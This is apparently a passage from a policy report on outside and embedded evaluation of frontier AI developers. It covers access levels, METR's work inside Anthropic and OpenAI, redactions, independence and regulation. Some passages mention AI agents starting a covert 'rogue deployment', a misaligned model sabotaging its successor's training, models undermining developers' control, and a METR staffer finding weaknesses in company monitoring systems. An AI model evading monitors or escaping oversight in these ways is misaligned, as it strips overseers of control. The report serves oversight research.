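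- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, including full internal test reports. It might suit an exceptional jump in ability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

The scheme is partly circular, because choosing a level of access requires already knowing roughly how capable the model is, which is what the test is meant to measure. If the developer relies on its own results and has underestimated the model, it will give outsiders too little access to discover the mistake. A safer rule would be to assume a large jump in capability until early tests suggest otherwise.

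Time matters at every level of access. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests, build special scaffolds or repeat runs that went wrong. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. But during a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model. AISI's results for Mythos Preview differed noticeably between two checkpoints, so even a careful test could mislead if it was run on the wrong version.

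### Evaluators inside the companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally, rather than assessing a model that was about to be released. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company shared its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.

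METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to stop it. Testing the model alone could have addressed means and perhaps motive, but to judge opportunity, METR had to know how well the companies monitored their agents.

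In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with a colleague from Redwood Research. These are some of the clearest gains from deeper access, because no test of a model's answers would have revealed weaknesses in the companies' systems.

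In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders should go further and become "embedded evaluators", who work inside a company with about the same access as its employees. It points out that outside tests have often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A misaligned model could do damage long before then, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The attack on Hugging Face also came from a model still in development, so a test of the final version could not have prevented it.

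An embedded evaluator might not have prevented it either, since an early warning from OpenAI's own staff never reached the people who needed it. Access gives outsiders a chance to notice warning signs, but they must also look in the right place, and someone must act on what they report.

Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

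OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four evaluators, including METR and Apollo. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including at checkpoints during training. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access. The evaluators instead get the access that they and OpenAI agree each assessment needs.

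### What METR learned at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, from August to October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

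METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of this.

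Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

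Even so, the access changed what the public knows. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but sounded more certain than the company was.

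The factor of two matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Leaks and costs

Deeper access creates more opportunities for leaks and misuse. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack. A record of how testers got past a company's filters would be valuable to criminals. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its token probabilities, and that evaluators who work with several companies could carry know-how from one to another.

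Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not obtain any sensitive information in either incident.

Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through an API or in the company's offices. They can also give testers temporary accounts and log their activity. Banks and drug companies already take similar precautions when they open sensitive records to inspectors. At Anthropic, evaluators use company equipment in company offices, which keeps files from leaving, but they will still remember what they learned. METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it will have to be particularly careful with what it learns.

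Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers also have secrets to protect, such as unpublished test questions. If testers work on a developer's computers, the developer could see those questions and train on them, even by accident, which would make later scores less meaningful. Technical tools can hide each side's data from the other, but Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them at scale.

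A more ordinary obstacle is the time and money that deeper access takes. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work and covered only one question. The developer also has to supply documents, answer questions and supervise access, and a long test may delay a release. A standard contract and a single contact person would save time. For models that could cause severe harm, the expense looks small compared with the cost of training. Finding people who are skilled enough to do the work and don't already work for a developer is probably harder than paying for it.

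### Independence and the right to publish

METR depends on companies for access, so it let any company in its spring pilot withdraw without readers knowing, as long as the company had not yet approved the release of its private information. Companies could not block the final report, but they could redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

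Some terms have since improved. According to a Ukrainian news article (Sizov, 2026), the October agreement doesn't let Anthropic veto METR's reports. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built, and METR may publicly criticise those redactions. But METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information for the November assessment, so that report doesn't show how much readers would see under the narrower terms.

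Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and explain how that limits its conclusions. Without that disclosure, a report with gaps in its evidence could look more complete than it is.

A company can also narrow an assessment after it starts. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question. METR could disclose the change but could not insist on finishing the check.

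Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't end its own supervision. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team turned down a job offer from the company. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

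METR's record suggests these ties don't stop it from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and publicly said that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and loosely framed questions. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it is unlikely to need the companies' money. It still needs their permission, so Gyges's point about authority is stronger than the charge of bias.

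More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have proposed stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, so that readers can see where they disagree. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control, speak directly to company boards and have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits. They want redactions to be limited in both time and subject. Several signatories work for organisations that could win such assignments, but the conditions would constrain those organisations as well as the companies. The letter's main weakness is that nobody can yet enforce the conditions.

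Access also has to produce findings that others can trust and use. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A black-box benchmark is easier to repeat than an embedded assessment, because another team can run the same tasks on the same model. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis of the redacted data. Embedded work is therefore a poor replacement for open testing, but a good way to verify claims that open testing can't check.

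Finally, a company can hear its evaluators' findings and not act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Public evidence on this is sparse. OpenAI says it has fixed the monitoring weaknesses from the October exercise that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified the repairs. A second visit to check them would be a simple test of whether outside findings lead to action.

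### What the rules require

Outside assessment is starting to become an obligation for developers rather than a favour they grant. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and the deadline for hiring an outside auditor is December 31, 2026. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The European Commission has the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself.

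The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, twice what METR had for Claude Opus 5.5. It also calls for "appropriate" access to the model and to information about it, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice, and suggest that their three levels could be used to define it. Apollo Research wants EU guidelines to define the "state of the art" as including fine-tuning, raw reasoning and activations. It also wants outside testers to get any kind of access that the developer used in its own tests, unless the developer can show that the testers don't need it.
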